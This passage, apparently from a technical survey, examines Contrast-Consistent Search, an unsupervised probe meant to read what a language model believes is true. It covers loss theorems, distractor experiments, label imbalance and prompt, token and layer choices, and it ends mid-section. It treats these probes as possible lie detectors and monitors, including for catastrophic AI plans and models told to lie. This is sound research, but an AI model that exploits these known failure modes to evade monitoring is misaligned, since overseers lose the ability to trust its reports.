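The midpoint-displacement probes were more accurate than CCS even though their scores clustered around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that CCS scores are probabilities. If the scores measured what the model believed, a cluster around 0.5 would mean that the model was undecided on nearly every question, which is unlikely given that the probe gets most of them right.

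This happens because a loss based on angles determines the direction of the weight vector but not its length, and the sigmoid turns length into apparent confidence. A total of 0.08 gives a score of 0.52. Making the weights ten times longer raises the score to 0.69, and making them a hundred times longer raises it to 0.9997. The answer is the same in all three cases, and the language model has not changed. CCS has a related problem, because the length of its weights depends partly on how long training lasts.

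An average prediction near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the two scores may both be near 0.5 or may contradict each other. Under the CCS prediction rule, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 average to 0.51, and so do the contradictory scores 0.97 and 0.95. The contradictory pair resembles those behind the bump in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

High scores are no easier to interpret, because the confidence loss pushes the probe towards them whether or not the model is sure. If a model treats a statement as 60% likely to be true, a faithful probe would give the pair scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These satisfy the consistency rule, but the confidence loss is 0.16. A probe that gave scores of 1 and 0 would have no loss, so training penalises an accurate report of uncertainty.

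About 70% of the statements that score 0.7 should be true before anyone reads that score as a 70% belief. Checking this requires labels, and even a good match would show only that the scores are calibrated, not that the model holds those beliefs. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

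## Does a low loss mean that the probe has found truth?

A probe can reach a very low CCS loss without finding truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can have a loss of zero for any way of dividing the questions into two groups. In experiments, probes trained with the CCS loss have picked up random words, the word "not" or a character's opinion instead of truth. Researchers still disagree about how many such features a language model represents. If there are only a few, someone could list them all and work out which one is truth.

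### Any grouping of the questions can reach zero loss

Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question begins with the letter W. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Here are its scores on four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Begins with W? | p⁺ | p⁻ | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
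| Was Napoleon born in Corsica? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Were the pyramids of Giza built in Peru? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Mercury a planet? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The consistency loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is zero for any h. One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the question begins with W. It gets two of the four questions right, and reversing its sign doesn't change that number. The first theorem is that, for every yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible loss and classifies the questions by that property.

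Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers these probes. It shows that for any probe and any desired set of answers, one can construct a new probe that has the same loss and gives those answers.

The construction keeps a pair's scores if the old probe already gives the desired answer, and otherwise replaces each score p with 1 − p. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The sum of the scores was 0.1 above one and is now 0.1 below it, so the squared error is still 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so the smallest is still 0.1. But the averaged prediction goes from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". This works for any pair whose averaged prediction isn't exactly 0.5.

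Someone could flip a probe's answers on any part of the dataset without changing its loss. A threshold such as "accept any probe with a loss below 0.01" can't separate truth from other groupings, since every grouping has a probe that meets it.

Both theorems assume that a probe can assign any two scores to each question. A linear probe has less freedom, because it must compute every score from the hidden state with the same weights. It can pick out questions that begin with W only if the hidden states encode that property in a suitable form, or if there are so few training questions that the probe can fit almost any answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that the theorems don't show that training would find such a probe. Whether it does depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model.

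The theorems don't settle whether CCS works, but they do rule out one argument for it, that the loss itself singles out truth. If a CCS probe finds truth, the explanation must lie in the hidden states and the training procedure, and we need experiments to test it.

### Low loss at chance accuracy

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the clearest example of probes that reach a low loss without finding truth. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and built contrast pairs from short factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These pairs are closer than film reviews to the examples that Burns and colleagues used to explain the method.

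Across many settings, the probes reached a low loss but were right on only 50% to 57% of the pairs. The detailed results come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which are more flexible than linear ones:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, plain sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
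| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

A constant probe has a loss of at least 0.2, and these probes' losses were 15 to 67 times lower. At layers 60 and 56, the probes achieved this by scoring nearly every plain sentence as true and nearly every negated sentence as false, although only about half of each group was true. At layer 52, the average scores were closer to 0.5, but the confidence loss was only 0.002, so the individual scores must have been close to 0 or 1. That probe had split the sentences by some other feature that was also unrelated to truth.

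Mean-centring should have hidden the negation, but it can fail to do so even when the data are also divided by the standard deviation, as Levinstein and Herrmann's were, because two groups can have the same average and spread and still differ. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is always 1 or −1 in plain sentences, while in negated sentences it is usually 0 and occasionally 3 or −3. With the right proportions, both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, yet a probe with a hidden layer can easily tell them apart.

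A linear probe cannot mark every plain sentence true and every negated one false, because centring gives its weighted sums the same average in both groups. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, which Levinstein and Herrmann published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, corrects the earlier account on this point and credits Daniel Filan with noticing the error. After normalisation, only the probes with a hidden layer detected negation, but the linear probes still found low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth.

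The correction makes the result more relevant to standard CCS, which uses linear probes, but also less surprising. The companies dataset had only 550 negated sentences, while the model's hidden states have several thousand entries, so a linear probe could fit almost any grouping of those pairs. CCS also doesn't always fail on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark trained CCS probes on statements about cities and their negations, and the probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary well.

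### Labels do not remove the problem

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels, following a 2023 design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These probes are small neural networks trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann checked whether the probes still worked on a topic left out of training, and then on negated statements. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best of ten probes in each case.

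| Test statements | Negations in training? | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | No | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated scientific facts | No | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated scientific facts | Yes, about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | No | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | No | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | Yes, about scientific facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

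A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, since it would have misclassified the negation of every fact it had classified correctly. The probes scored around 40%, so the negation affected their outputs, but not nearly enough. Adding negated statements on another topic to the training set helped, but accuracy never exceeded 63%, even though that training set also included the original version of each test statement.

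One possible reason is that language models encode truth together with *polarity*, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Schouten and Bloem reproduced an earlier finding that the two share a subspace, a small set of directions. A direction in this subspace could put true statements on one side when they are affirmative and on the other when they are negated. A probe that learned such a direction from affirmative statements would classify those accurately but misclassify negated ones.

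Labels at least determine what a probe should answer on the training questions. CCS has no labels, and its consistency rule is a weak substitute. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that for any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one. So "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability as well as "true" does.

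That identity is correct, but CCS checks something slightly different, because the probe scores two texts. Suppose it scored each text on whether it was "true and commonly believed". For a popular misconception, both texts would score 0, because the false one isn't true and the true one isn't commonly believed. The consistency loss would then be 1, so CCS would penalise this property if the dataset contained enough misconceptions. "Most people believe this" is harder for CCS to rule out, because it gives one text a high score and the other a low one whenever most people have settled on an answer, whether or not they are right.

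### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added a feature that competes with truth to see what CCS would learn. They used film reviews, yes-or-no questions about passages (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). They tested three language models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

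In one experiment, both texts about a review ended with the same extra word. It was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair a high score, which the consistency loss penalises heavily. A low loss requires a probe that combines the extra word with the answer before it:

| | Answer is "positive" | Answer is "negative" |
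|---|---|---|
| Text ends in "Banana" | 1 | 0 |
| Text ends in "Shed" | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to one, so the loss is zero, and the probe predicts "positive" for every review that ends in "Banana". This is the probe from the first theorem. Centring doesn't remove the pattern, because both columns have the same average. A linear probe can produce these scores only if the hidden states encode the combination of the answer and the extra word, as well as each one separately. If each total were just one number for the answer plus another for the word, the two diagonals of the table would have equal sums, but here one diagonal contains only ones and the other only zeros.

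In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the film reviews well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the extra words were added. The top-component method and k-means clustering mostly sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The CCS results varied with the random seed. Many probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy, while others did not.

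The hidden states still encoded truth. In a plot of the first three principal components, the points formed two clear groups by extra word and, less clearly, two by sentiment. On DBpedia, the same model showed the opposite ordering, with the correct choice of topic along the first principal component and the extra word along the second. There the top-component method and k-means did well on the real task, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word. A distractor feature therefore has to be more salient than truth to make these methods fail, and CCS seems to be less predictable than the simpler methods when both features are prominent.

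Adding "Banana" to the end of a film review is artificial, so a second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. On Chinchilla, CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time, CCS did not learn different features with different random seeds. The problem appeared in every layer tested.

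One mention of Alice's opinion misled the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it had too little effect on the instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, so the main comparison used five mentions for that model. Even then, its CCS probes were more divided, though with enough repetition they followed Alice too. Random words also distracted this model less, but some CCS probes still learned them. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is responsible for this resistance.

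These results do not prove that the probes read Alice's beliefs. According to a footnote in the paper, a probe could get the same result by checking whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", the words match when the text ends with "positive" and differ when it ends with "negative". This feature would satisfy the consistency rule without the model representing anybody's opinion. Either way, the probe misses the sentiment of the review, but only a probe that reads Alice's beliefs would support the idea that CCS confuses what a model believes with what a character believes.

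### An opinion that the prompt only implies

A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The modified prompt said that Alice classified texts by topic and disliked capitalism, so she always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company and the correct answer otherwise. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers chose the sign of each probe using only the other half, so that the choice couldn't hide wrong answers about companies.

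On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company. They still did relatively well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The top-component method and k-means mostly still gave the correct topic. The CCS probes differed only in their random starts, so two researchers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether CCS resists the distraction.

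Each text in the contrast pair ends with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". For a text about a company, the sentence that correctly describes Alice's behaviour is the one that gives the wrong topic. A probe that follows Alice might therefore be tracking whether the last sentence is true of Alice, or whether it is the likely continuation, rather than her opinion about the topic. All of these differ from the answer the researchers wanted, and the CCS loss cannot distinguish between them.

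The effect did not appear in the other two models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, CCS was accurate on both kinds of text with either prompt. On T5-11B, it was right on only about 60% of the texts about other topics with either prompt, but did much better on texts about companies. This suggests that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies and could not tell the other thirteen topics apart.

### Newer tests with subtler distractors

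In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Llama 3.1 8B and a wider range of methods. Besides CCS, they included the top-component method, probes trained on an easy task with labels, combinations of many probes, and prompting methods that use the model's own answers. Their main dataset consisted of school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to judge which solution was better. For each problem, they picked one of the solutions at random and added one of three distractors:

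| Distractor | What changed | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says that a professor gave this solution's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra or altered punctuation marks | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. This fits the earlier results but remains a hypothesis, because they infer the salience from the damage rather than measuring it separately.

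The professor test is also relevant to the footnote about Alice. The professor gives a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False", so a probe can't succeed by detecting whether the opinion and the final word match. The result doesn't rule out a more elaborate kind of matching, in which the probe relies on the professor's number appearing in one of the solutions.

Another test used a distractor that was already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The test used two uncorrelated labels for each statement, one for whether it was factually correct and one for its political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers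 from nearly every method, including CCS, still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

This failure occurred without a planted word or an invented character, so a researcher who used CCS to check political claims could sort them by party without noticing. However, the result may partly reflect what information the model contains. A model with 8 billion parameters can probably classify a statement as left-wing more easily than it can check a politician's figures, and no probe can extract an answer that the hidden states don't contain.

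Comments from a news site showed the same pattern with toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples. The model's lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation here, since sexual explicitness is usually obvious from the text.

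Probes trained with labels on an easy task failed along with CCS, so the consistency rule isn't the only cause of the failures. Cluster normalisation, a proposed remedy for salient distractors, didn't noticeably improve CCS in the professor test.

### Twenty directions, or one feature?

If many features can pass the CCS test, the number of such features in a language model matters. In December 2022, Burns proposed that truth might be one of only a few "truth-like" features, which are consistent in the way truth is. CCS would then only have to find the candidates, and further tests could identify the right one. With 16 candidates, for instance, four well-chosen yes-or-no tests could be enough.

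A result in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* seemed to count against this. Roger found 20 probes at right angles to one another, and the later ones were nearly as accurate as the first. With one UnifiedQA probe for all the datasets, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions were good candidates for the model's beliefs.

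Picking one of 20 directions takes between four and five yes-or-no tests. But Roger noted that sums of these directions often worked well too. If every subset of the 20 is a candidate, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, and picking one takes 20 tests.

Roger then found a single direction that contained everything a linear probe could use. It runs from the average state of false texts to the average state of true ones, so finding it requires labels. After Roger removed this direction from the hidden states, the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression fell to about 50%.

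A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a hidden state has four entries that all hold the same truth value, so true texts have the state (1, 1, 1, 1) and false texts (−1, −1, −1, −1). A probe that reads only the first entry classifies every text correctly. If we delete that entry, a probe that reads only the second is just as accurate. The same holds for the third and fourth, so four probes at right angles to each other all have 100% accuracy. The difference between the average true state and the average false state is (2, 2, 2, 2). Removing that direction subtracts from each state the average of its own entries, which turns every state into (0, 0, 0, 0), so no probe can tell true texts from false ones.

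In this example, there are four accurate directions but only one feature. A commenter on Roger's post made the same point with a noisier version, in which each entry is a slightly different copy of one number. Another commenter built artificial data with the same behaviour and suggested that the result might be a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models. Roger agreed that the result isn't specific to neural networks, but added that it isn't guaranteed for all data. A few extreme points can shift the averages so much that a good classifier remains after the difference between the averages is removed.

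Burns replied that the original work had never claimed to find a unique direction. Burns cared less about the number of directions than about whether they sort statements differently. If all 20 probes put the same statements in the same two groups, they are interchangeable for getting answers. Burns took the mean-difference result as a sign that these models have only one truth-like feature, and suggested looking for its direction without labels by using CCS to sort the texts into two groups and then taking the difference between the groups' averages.

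Burns's reading is better on the geometry, because directions at right angles can represent the same thing. But the experiment can't show that there is only one truth-like feature. Roger used only datasets that the models handle well, and on such ordinary questions, the truth, common opinion and a typical expert's answer are mostly the same. Probes for these three features would therefore give nearly the same answers. Telling them apart would require questions where those answers differ, such as questions about popular misconceptions.

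### The beliefs of simulated characters

Farquhar and colleagues argue that there are many truth-like features. Knowing what different people believe helps a person predict text on the internet, so a language model should also benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, followers of various superstitions and many famous people. Each of these sets of beliefs is largely consistent, so each could give a low CCS loss.

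This argument also applies to methods with stricter rules than CCS, such as requiring a probe to handle "and" and "or" correctly or to give the same answer to a paraphrase. Such rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a well-informed character's beliefs would satisfy them about as well as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect future methods based on consistency to have the same problem, though they present this as speculation.

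There is good evidence that models can represent many features, but still little evidence that each character's beliefs have their own direction, one that separates what the character believes from what it doesn't on every subject. The two experiments with Alice come closest to showing such a direction, but both have other explanations. They also show that the feature CCS finds depends on the prompt. A character the prompt doesn't mention may not be salient enough for CCS to find. That would leave fewer candidates in any one setting, but the model's own view might not be among them.

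Even a short list could be hard to use. Questions about popular misconceptions would eliminate "most people believe this", and questions about politics might eliminate a partisan character. But no question with a known answer can separate the model's own view from that of a simulated expert who is right about everything people can check. The two could differ only on questions people can't answer, which are the questions Burns and colleagues wanted a method without labels for. A test without known answers would need some other sign of what the model believes, such as the written reasoning Cooney used to check lie detectors.

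## Which datasets, prompts and layers make it fail?

CCS tends to fail when something other than truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair. Which difference is most prominent depends partly on choices made before training, such as the questions, their wording, and the token and layer to read. Burns and colleagues point out that the model must also be able to judge whether the input is true, and must actually do so, or even a probe trained with labels would fail.

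CCS can fail even when that condition is met. On DBpedia, the topic-classification dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS, the top-component method and k-means all did little better than guessing with T5-11B, although logistic regression could solve the task from the same hidden states. They suggest that the correct topic was not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to pick up. A bad choice of dataset, prompt or layer can therefore cause failure in two ways, and it takes labels to tell them apart. The model may never compute the answer, or its hidden states may contain the answer but make something else more prominent.

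### Too many questions with the same answer

Mean-centring works as intended only if "Yes" is the correct answer to about half the questions and "No" to the rest. This balance depends on the choice of questions, because every contrast pair contains one true text and one false one whichever answer is correct.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false, and "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions. The average of this entry over the "Yes" states is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting the average leaves 2(1 − q) where "Yes" is correct and −2q where "No" is correct. The remaining variance is

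q · (2(1 − q))² + (1 − q) · (2q)² = 4q(1 − q)

The "No" states are the mirror image, so they have the same variance.

| Share of "Yes" answers (q) | Centred entry, "Yes" correct | Centred entry, "No" correct | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | no such questions | 0 |

If every answer is "Yes", centring removes truth completely. A milder imbalance leaves some of it but causes two problems.

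One problem with unbalanced datasets is that centring moves the cut-off between "Yes" and "No". Suppose that, before centring, the truth entry of the "Yes" state minus that of the "No" state is 2 if "Yes" is correct and −2 if "No" is. CCS answers "Yes" when this difference is above the dataset's average, which is 0 if the set is balanced but 1.6 if 90% of the correct answers are "Yes". Real differences are noisy, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a probe that points exactly along the truth direction gets 98% of the balanced set right. It gets only 69% of the unbalanced set right, compared with 90% for always answering "Yes".

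Truth also becomes harder to find. Suppose a distractor feature also flips between the two texts of a pair, and its entry is 0.7 or −0.7 equally often, giving it a variance of 0.49. Truth has more variance than that when 80% of the answers are "Yes", but less when 90% are. At 90%, a method that favors high variance would pick the distractor.

While trying to replicate the original results, Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed the unstated assumption that labels are balanced. They illustrate the moving cut-off with a drawing of three questions, only one of which has "Yes" as its correct answer. Centring reverses the order of the true and false texts in one pair, so even a probe along the right direction gets only two of the three questions right.

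Angsten and Hays then tested real data, using some of the original models and datasets and removing questions with one of the two answers to create an imbalance. On film reviews, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. They were surprised by how well CCS performed on some datasets despite the imbalance. The milder decline on RTE may partly reflect a low starting point, because CCS has performed close to chance on RTE in several other experiments.

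On the film reviews, the AUROC fell along with the accuracy. This suggests that the probe's direction got worse too, since moving the cut-off changes which questions get a "Yes" but hardly changes how the probe ranks them.

A later result fits this account less well. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. Each prompt showed one solution and asked whether it was true. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and the top-component method much worse, as expected, but training only on incorrect ones gave results similar to or better than those from a balanced set.

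The formula gives zero variance in both cases, so it can't explain why only one did harm. It assumes that every true text has the same truth entry and every false text has the opposite one. In practice, the model may represent a solution with an absurd answer as more wrong than one with a small slip. If two incorrect solutions have differences of −3 and −1, centring turns these into −1 and 1, which still vary along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less along it. This is only a possible explanation, and Canavan and colleagues simply call the result surprising.

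The test also didn't penalise the probes for a misplaced cut-off, because it measured how well they ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Getting an actual "Yes" or "No" requires a cut-off, and centring on a one-sided set puts it in the wrong place.

Imbalance matters most when the aim is to catch rare events. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each plan an AI proposes would be catastrophic, where the answer should nearly always be "No". The command sequences that Canavan and colleagues used are a small-scale version of this problem. The unsupervised methods had modest scores on them, and even those may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have improved its score by recognising the weaker model's commands.

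Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from the model's own answers and using them to rebalance the training set. They didn't test this, and they warn that a distractor or unanswerable questions could spoil the rough labels too.

### How the question is worded

Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, none with a planted distractor. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and randomly paired each question with a true or a false answer. The default prompt gave the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and ended in "True" or "False".

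The "literal" prompt began with instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt said that a Professor Smith had received these instructions. Farquhar and colleagues copied this text word for word from TruthfulQA, whose creators had found that it improved the answers models generated.

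On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the top-component method and k-means. A plot of the first three principal components showed no separation between true and false answers with the default prompt, and some separation with the others. The prompt's effect was less systematic in the other two models. T5-11B was mostly at chance with all three prompts, while k-means did clearly better on T5-FLAN-XXL with the professor prompt.

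Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on an instruction to take questions literally. But the instruction could change what the model does with the question. Without it, the model may predict how a typical person would judge the answer, and with it, the model may be more likely to consider whether the answer is accurate. The condition from Burns and colleagues would then hold for one prompt and fail for the other, even though the model has the same knowledge. Both explanations fit the experiment's results.

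Either way, the researcher has to pick a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues knew the default prompt was worse because they had the correct answers. On questions that nobody can answer, a researcher would have three probes that disagree and no principled reason to prefer one.

Training on many wordings at once doesn't remove the problem. Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference between using one template and using several on their other datasets. The single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the three models and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla, where it also reduced variation between seeds.

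In the original experiments, CCS seemed fairly robust to rewording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts ranged from 2.5 points for GPT-J to 4.1 points for RoBERTa. But a probe can have a small spread because it works badly, since one that does little better than guessing will score about the same with almost any wording. GPT-J had both the smallest spread and the lowest accuracy. The prompts were also all ordinary ways of asking the same question, and none added instructions on how to judge the answer.

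### Which token the probe reads

The hidden state at the last token can contain information from the whole text, but it doesn't necessarily represent clearly whether the text is true. In the last layer, it serves mainly to predict the next token.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested how much this matters by adding the same short ending to both texts in each pair. He reasoned that if CCS detects whether a statement is true, it should still do so when a few more words follow the statement.

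| Ending after the answer | GPT-J, last layer | GPT-J, eight layers earlier | UnifiedQA encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full stop | No real change | About the same as the last layer | No effect |
| "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" | Much worse | Better than the last layer | No effect |

Roger tentatively suggests that the two models use their last layers differently. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its final hidden states to a decoder, so those states must contain a full account of the question for the decoder to write an answer. GPT-J builds up abstract information in its earlier layers and may then discard whatever doesn't help predict the next token. The truth of the answer can affect what comes right after "Yes" or "No", but other things may matter more after a distracting phrase.

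Two details don't fit this explanation neatly. Logistic regression stayed accurate on GPT-J's last layer even with the distracting endings, and Roger couldn't explain why. The information was evidently still there, but it may have become less prominent. Also, the natural next token after "Mark for this question:" is a mark, which ought to depend on whether the answer was right. If GPT-J keeps whatever helps it predict the next token, truth should have been especially easy to find with that ending.

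A full stop also did little harm to CCS on most of the datasets Schouten and Bloem tried with Llama-2-7B, although it badly affected the top-component method on some. They note that the feature distinguishing the two texts is often among the first principal components, especially at the answer token. But it isn't always the first. On RTE, the first component of the differences was 49% accurate at the answer token, and the second was 68% accurate. At the full stop, the figures were 58% and 66%. Changing the token didn't help much on this dataset, because the first component captured something other than truth at both positions.

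Another option is to average the hidden states over all tokens. Ying and colleagues chose this for their supervised probes after comparing it with alternatives such as reading only the last token. Averaging helps CCS less when the answer comes at the end, because in a left-to-right model every token before the answer has the same hidden state in both texts and adds nothing to the difference. If only the last of 50 tokens differs, averaging divides the difference by 50 but leaves its direction unchanged. It also mixes in a lot of material that the two texts share, which the consistency loss then has to cancel.

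### Which layer it reads, and in which kind of model

Roger recommends taking activations from before the last layer in GPT-style models, because this makes CCS less sensitive to how the prompt ends. The advantage was large only when the prompt had a distracting ending. With the original prompts, GPT-J's middle layers were very slightly more accurate than its last layer.

Burns and colleagues found that CCS did better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. Roger found that UnifiedQA did best at the last layer of its encoder. These results may well agree, because the encoder comes before the decoder, so its last layer is around the middle of the network.

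The best layer also seems to depend on the model and the task. Farquhar and colleagues found that the choice of layer made little difference overall in Chinchilla, but Wen and colleagues saw accuracy vary significantly between layers and needed labels to pick the best one for their comparison with another method. Ying and colleagues also used labels to choose layer 33 of an 80-layer Llama model. They found that the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family they tested, so a layer chosen on one version may carry over to the other.

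Even supervised probes, which are trained with labels, can fail at late layers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained such probes on cases where a model was supposed to answer truthfully, then tested them on cases where it was supposed to lie. The probes ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards at the final layer but perfectly at some earlier layers.

CCS performed weakly on GPT-J, which raised the question of whether it suits left-to-right models. Collin Burns acknowledged that it seemed to work less consistently in these models, for reasons the original team didn't understand well. In reply to Roger, Burns called for more work on them. Burns also suggested testing T5 and DeBERTa without instruction tuning, because UnifiedQA's training on question answering may have made truth unusually prominent.

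CCS can work on left-to-right models, since it was often accurate in more recent experiments on Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3. Both experiments used activations from a middle layer and mostly simpler material than the original ten datasets, including plain factual statements, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the layer, the questions or the newer models.

In the original test, CCS did almost as badly on RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions, as it did on GPT-J. Logistic regression did much better on both models, which suggests that the information was present but not salient. CCS may fail here because the models represent whether the final word matches the tone of the review. A review that calls a film "a great cure for insomnia" contains a positive word but is negative overall. A probe that matches "positive" to "great" would satisfy the consistency rule on every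 such pair and still get the answer wrong.

### Questions with no definite answer

CCS assumes that one of the two texts is true. Burns and colleagues limited the method to questions with well-defined answers and left less clear-cut ones to future work. But a set of questions that people can't answer may also include some that have no answer, or that the model can't answer. A useful probe would give these a score in the middle.

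Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B by mixing solutions to maths problems with political value statements. One statement was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to remove checkable claims from the statements. A method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political statements.

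They measured this with *relative confidence*. Let G be the scores for the maths solutions, P the scores for the political statements, and μ the average of each group. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when each group counts equally. Some simple cases show how the measure behaves:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
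|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | all 0 | 100% |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 80% |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | −0.8 and −1.2 | 2% |

In the first case, the method gives confident predictions only for maths. In the third, its predictions are equally confident for maths and politics. In the last, it mainly separates maths from politics.

Every unsupervised method and every method trained on an easier task had a relative confidence below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths questions. If the two groups have the same average score, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. Good performance on the answerable maths questions therefore did not indicate that a method would give low-confidence scores to the political ones.

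Supervised probes did better when their training data included political statements with a target score of 0.5. So the hidden states contained enough information to distinguish statements with an answer from those without one, but someone had to mark which statements had no answer before the probes could use that information.

CCS failed differently, by separating the examples by the dataset they came from. This resembles the last row of the table, though the scores were less extreme. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing maths problems with political statements is unrealistic and makes the source of each example unusually easy to detect. If the questions were on similar subjects, CCS might not have such an obvious feature to separate them by.

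Training would still discourage the probe from giving intermediate scores, because the confidence loss penalises them on every pair, even when the question has no answer.

The test also depends on what an intermediate score should mean. A model may associate a political statement with approval as strongly as it associates a correct solution with correctness. A confident score could then accurately reflect the model's leaning towards the statement, but a reader couldn't tell from the score whether it reflected this leaning or knowledge of a fact.

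## Does the probe still report the truth when the model's answer is false?

CCS sometimes keeps giving correct answers when the model's own answers are wrong, but the evidence is limited. Burns and colleagues could test this properly on only one of their six models. On models trained to make systematic mistakes, CCS was clearly more accurate than the models' answers but clearly less accurate than probes trained with labels. When a model lied while playing a role, CCS was right 73% of the time, with large differences between training runs.

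### A misleading prefix

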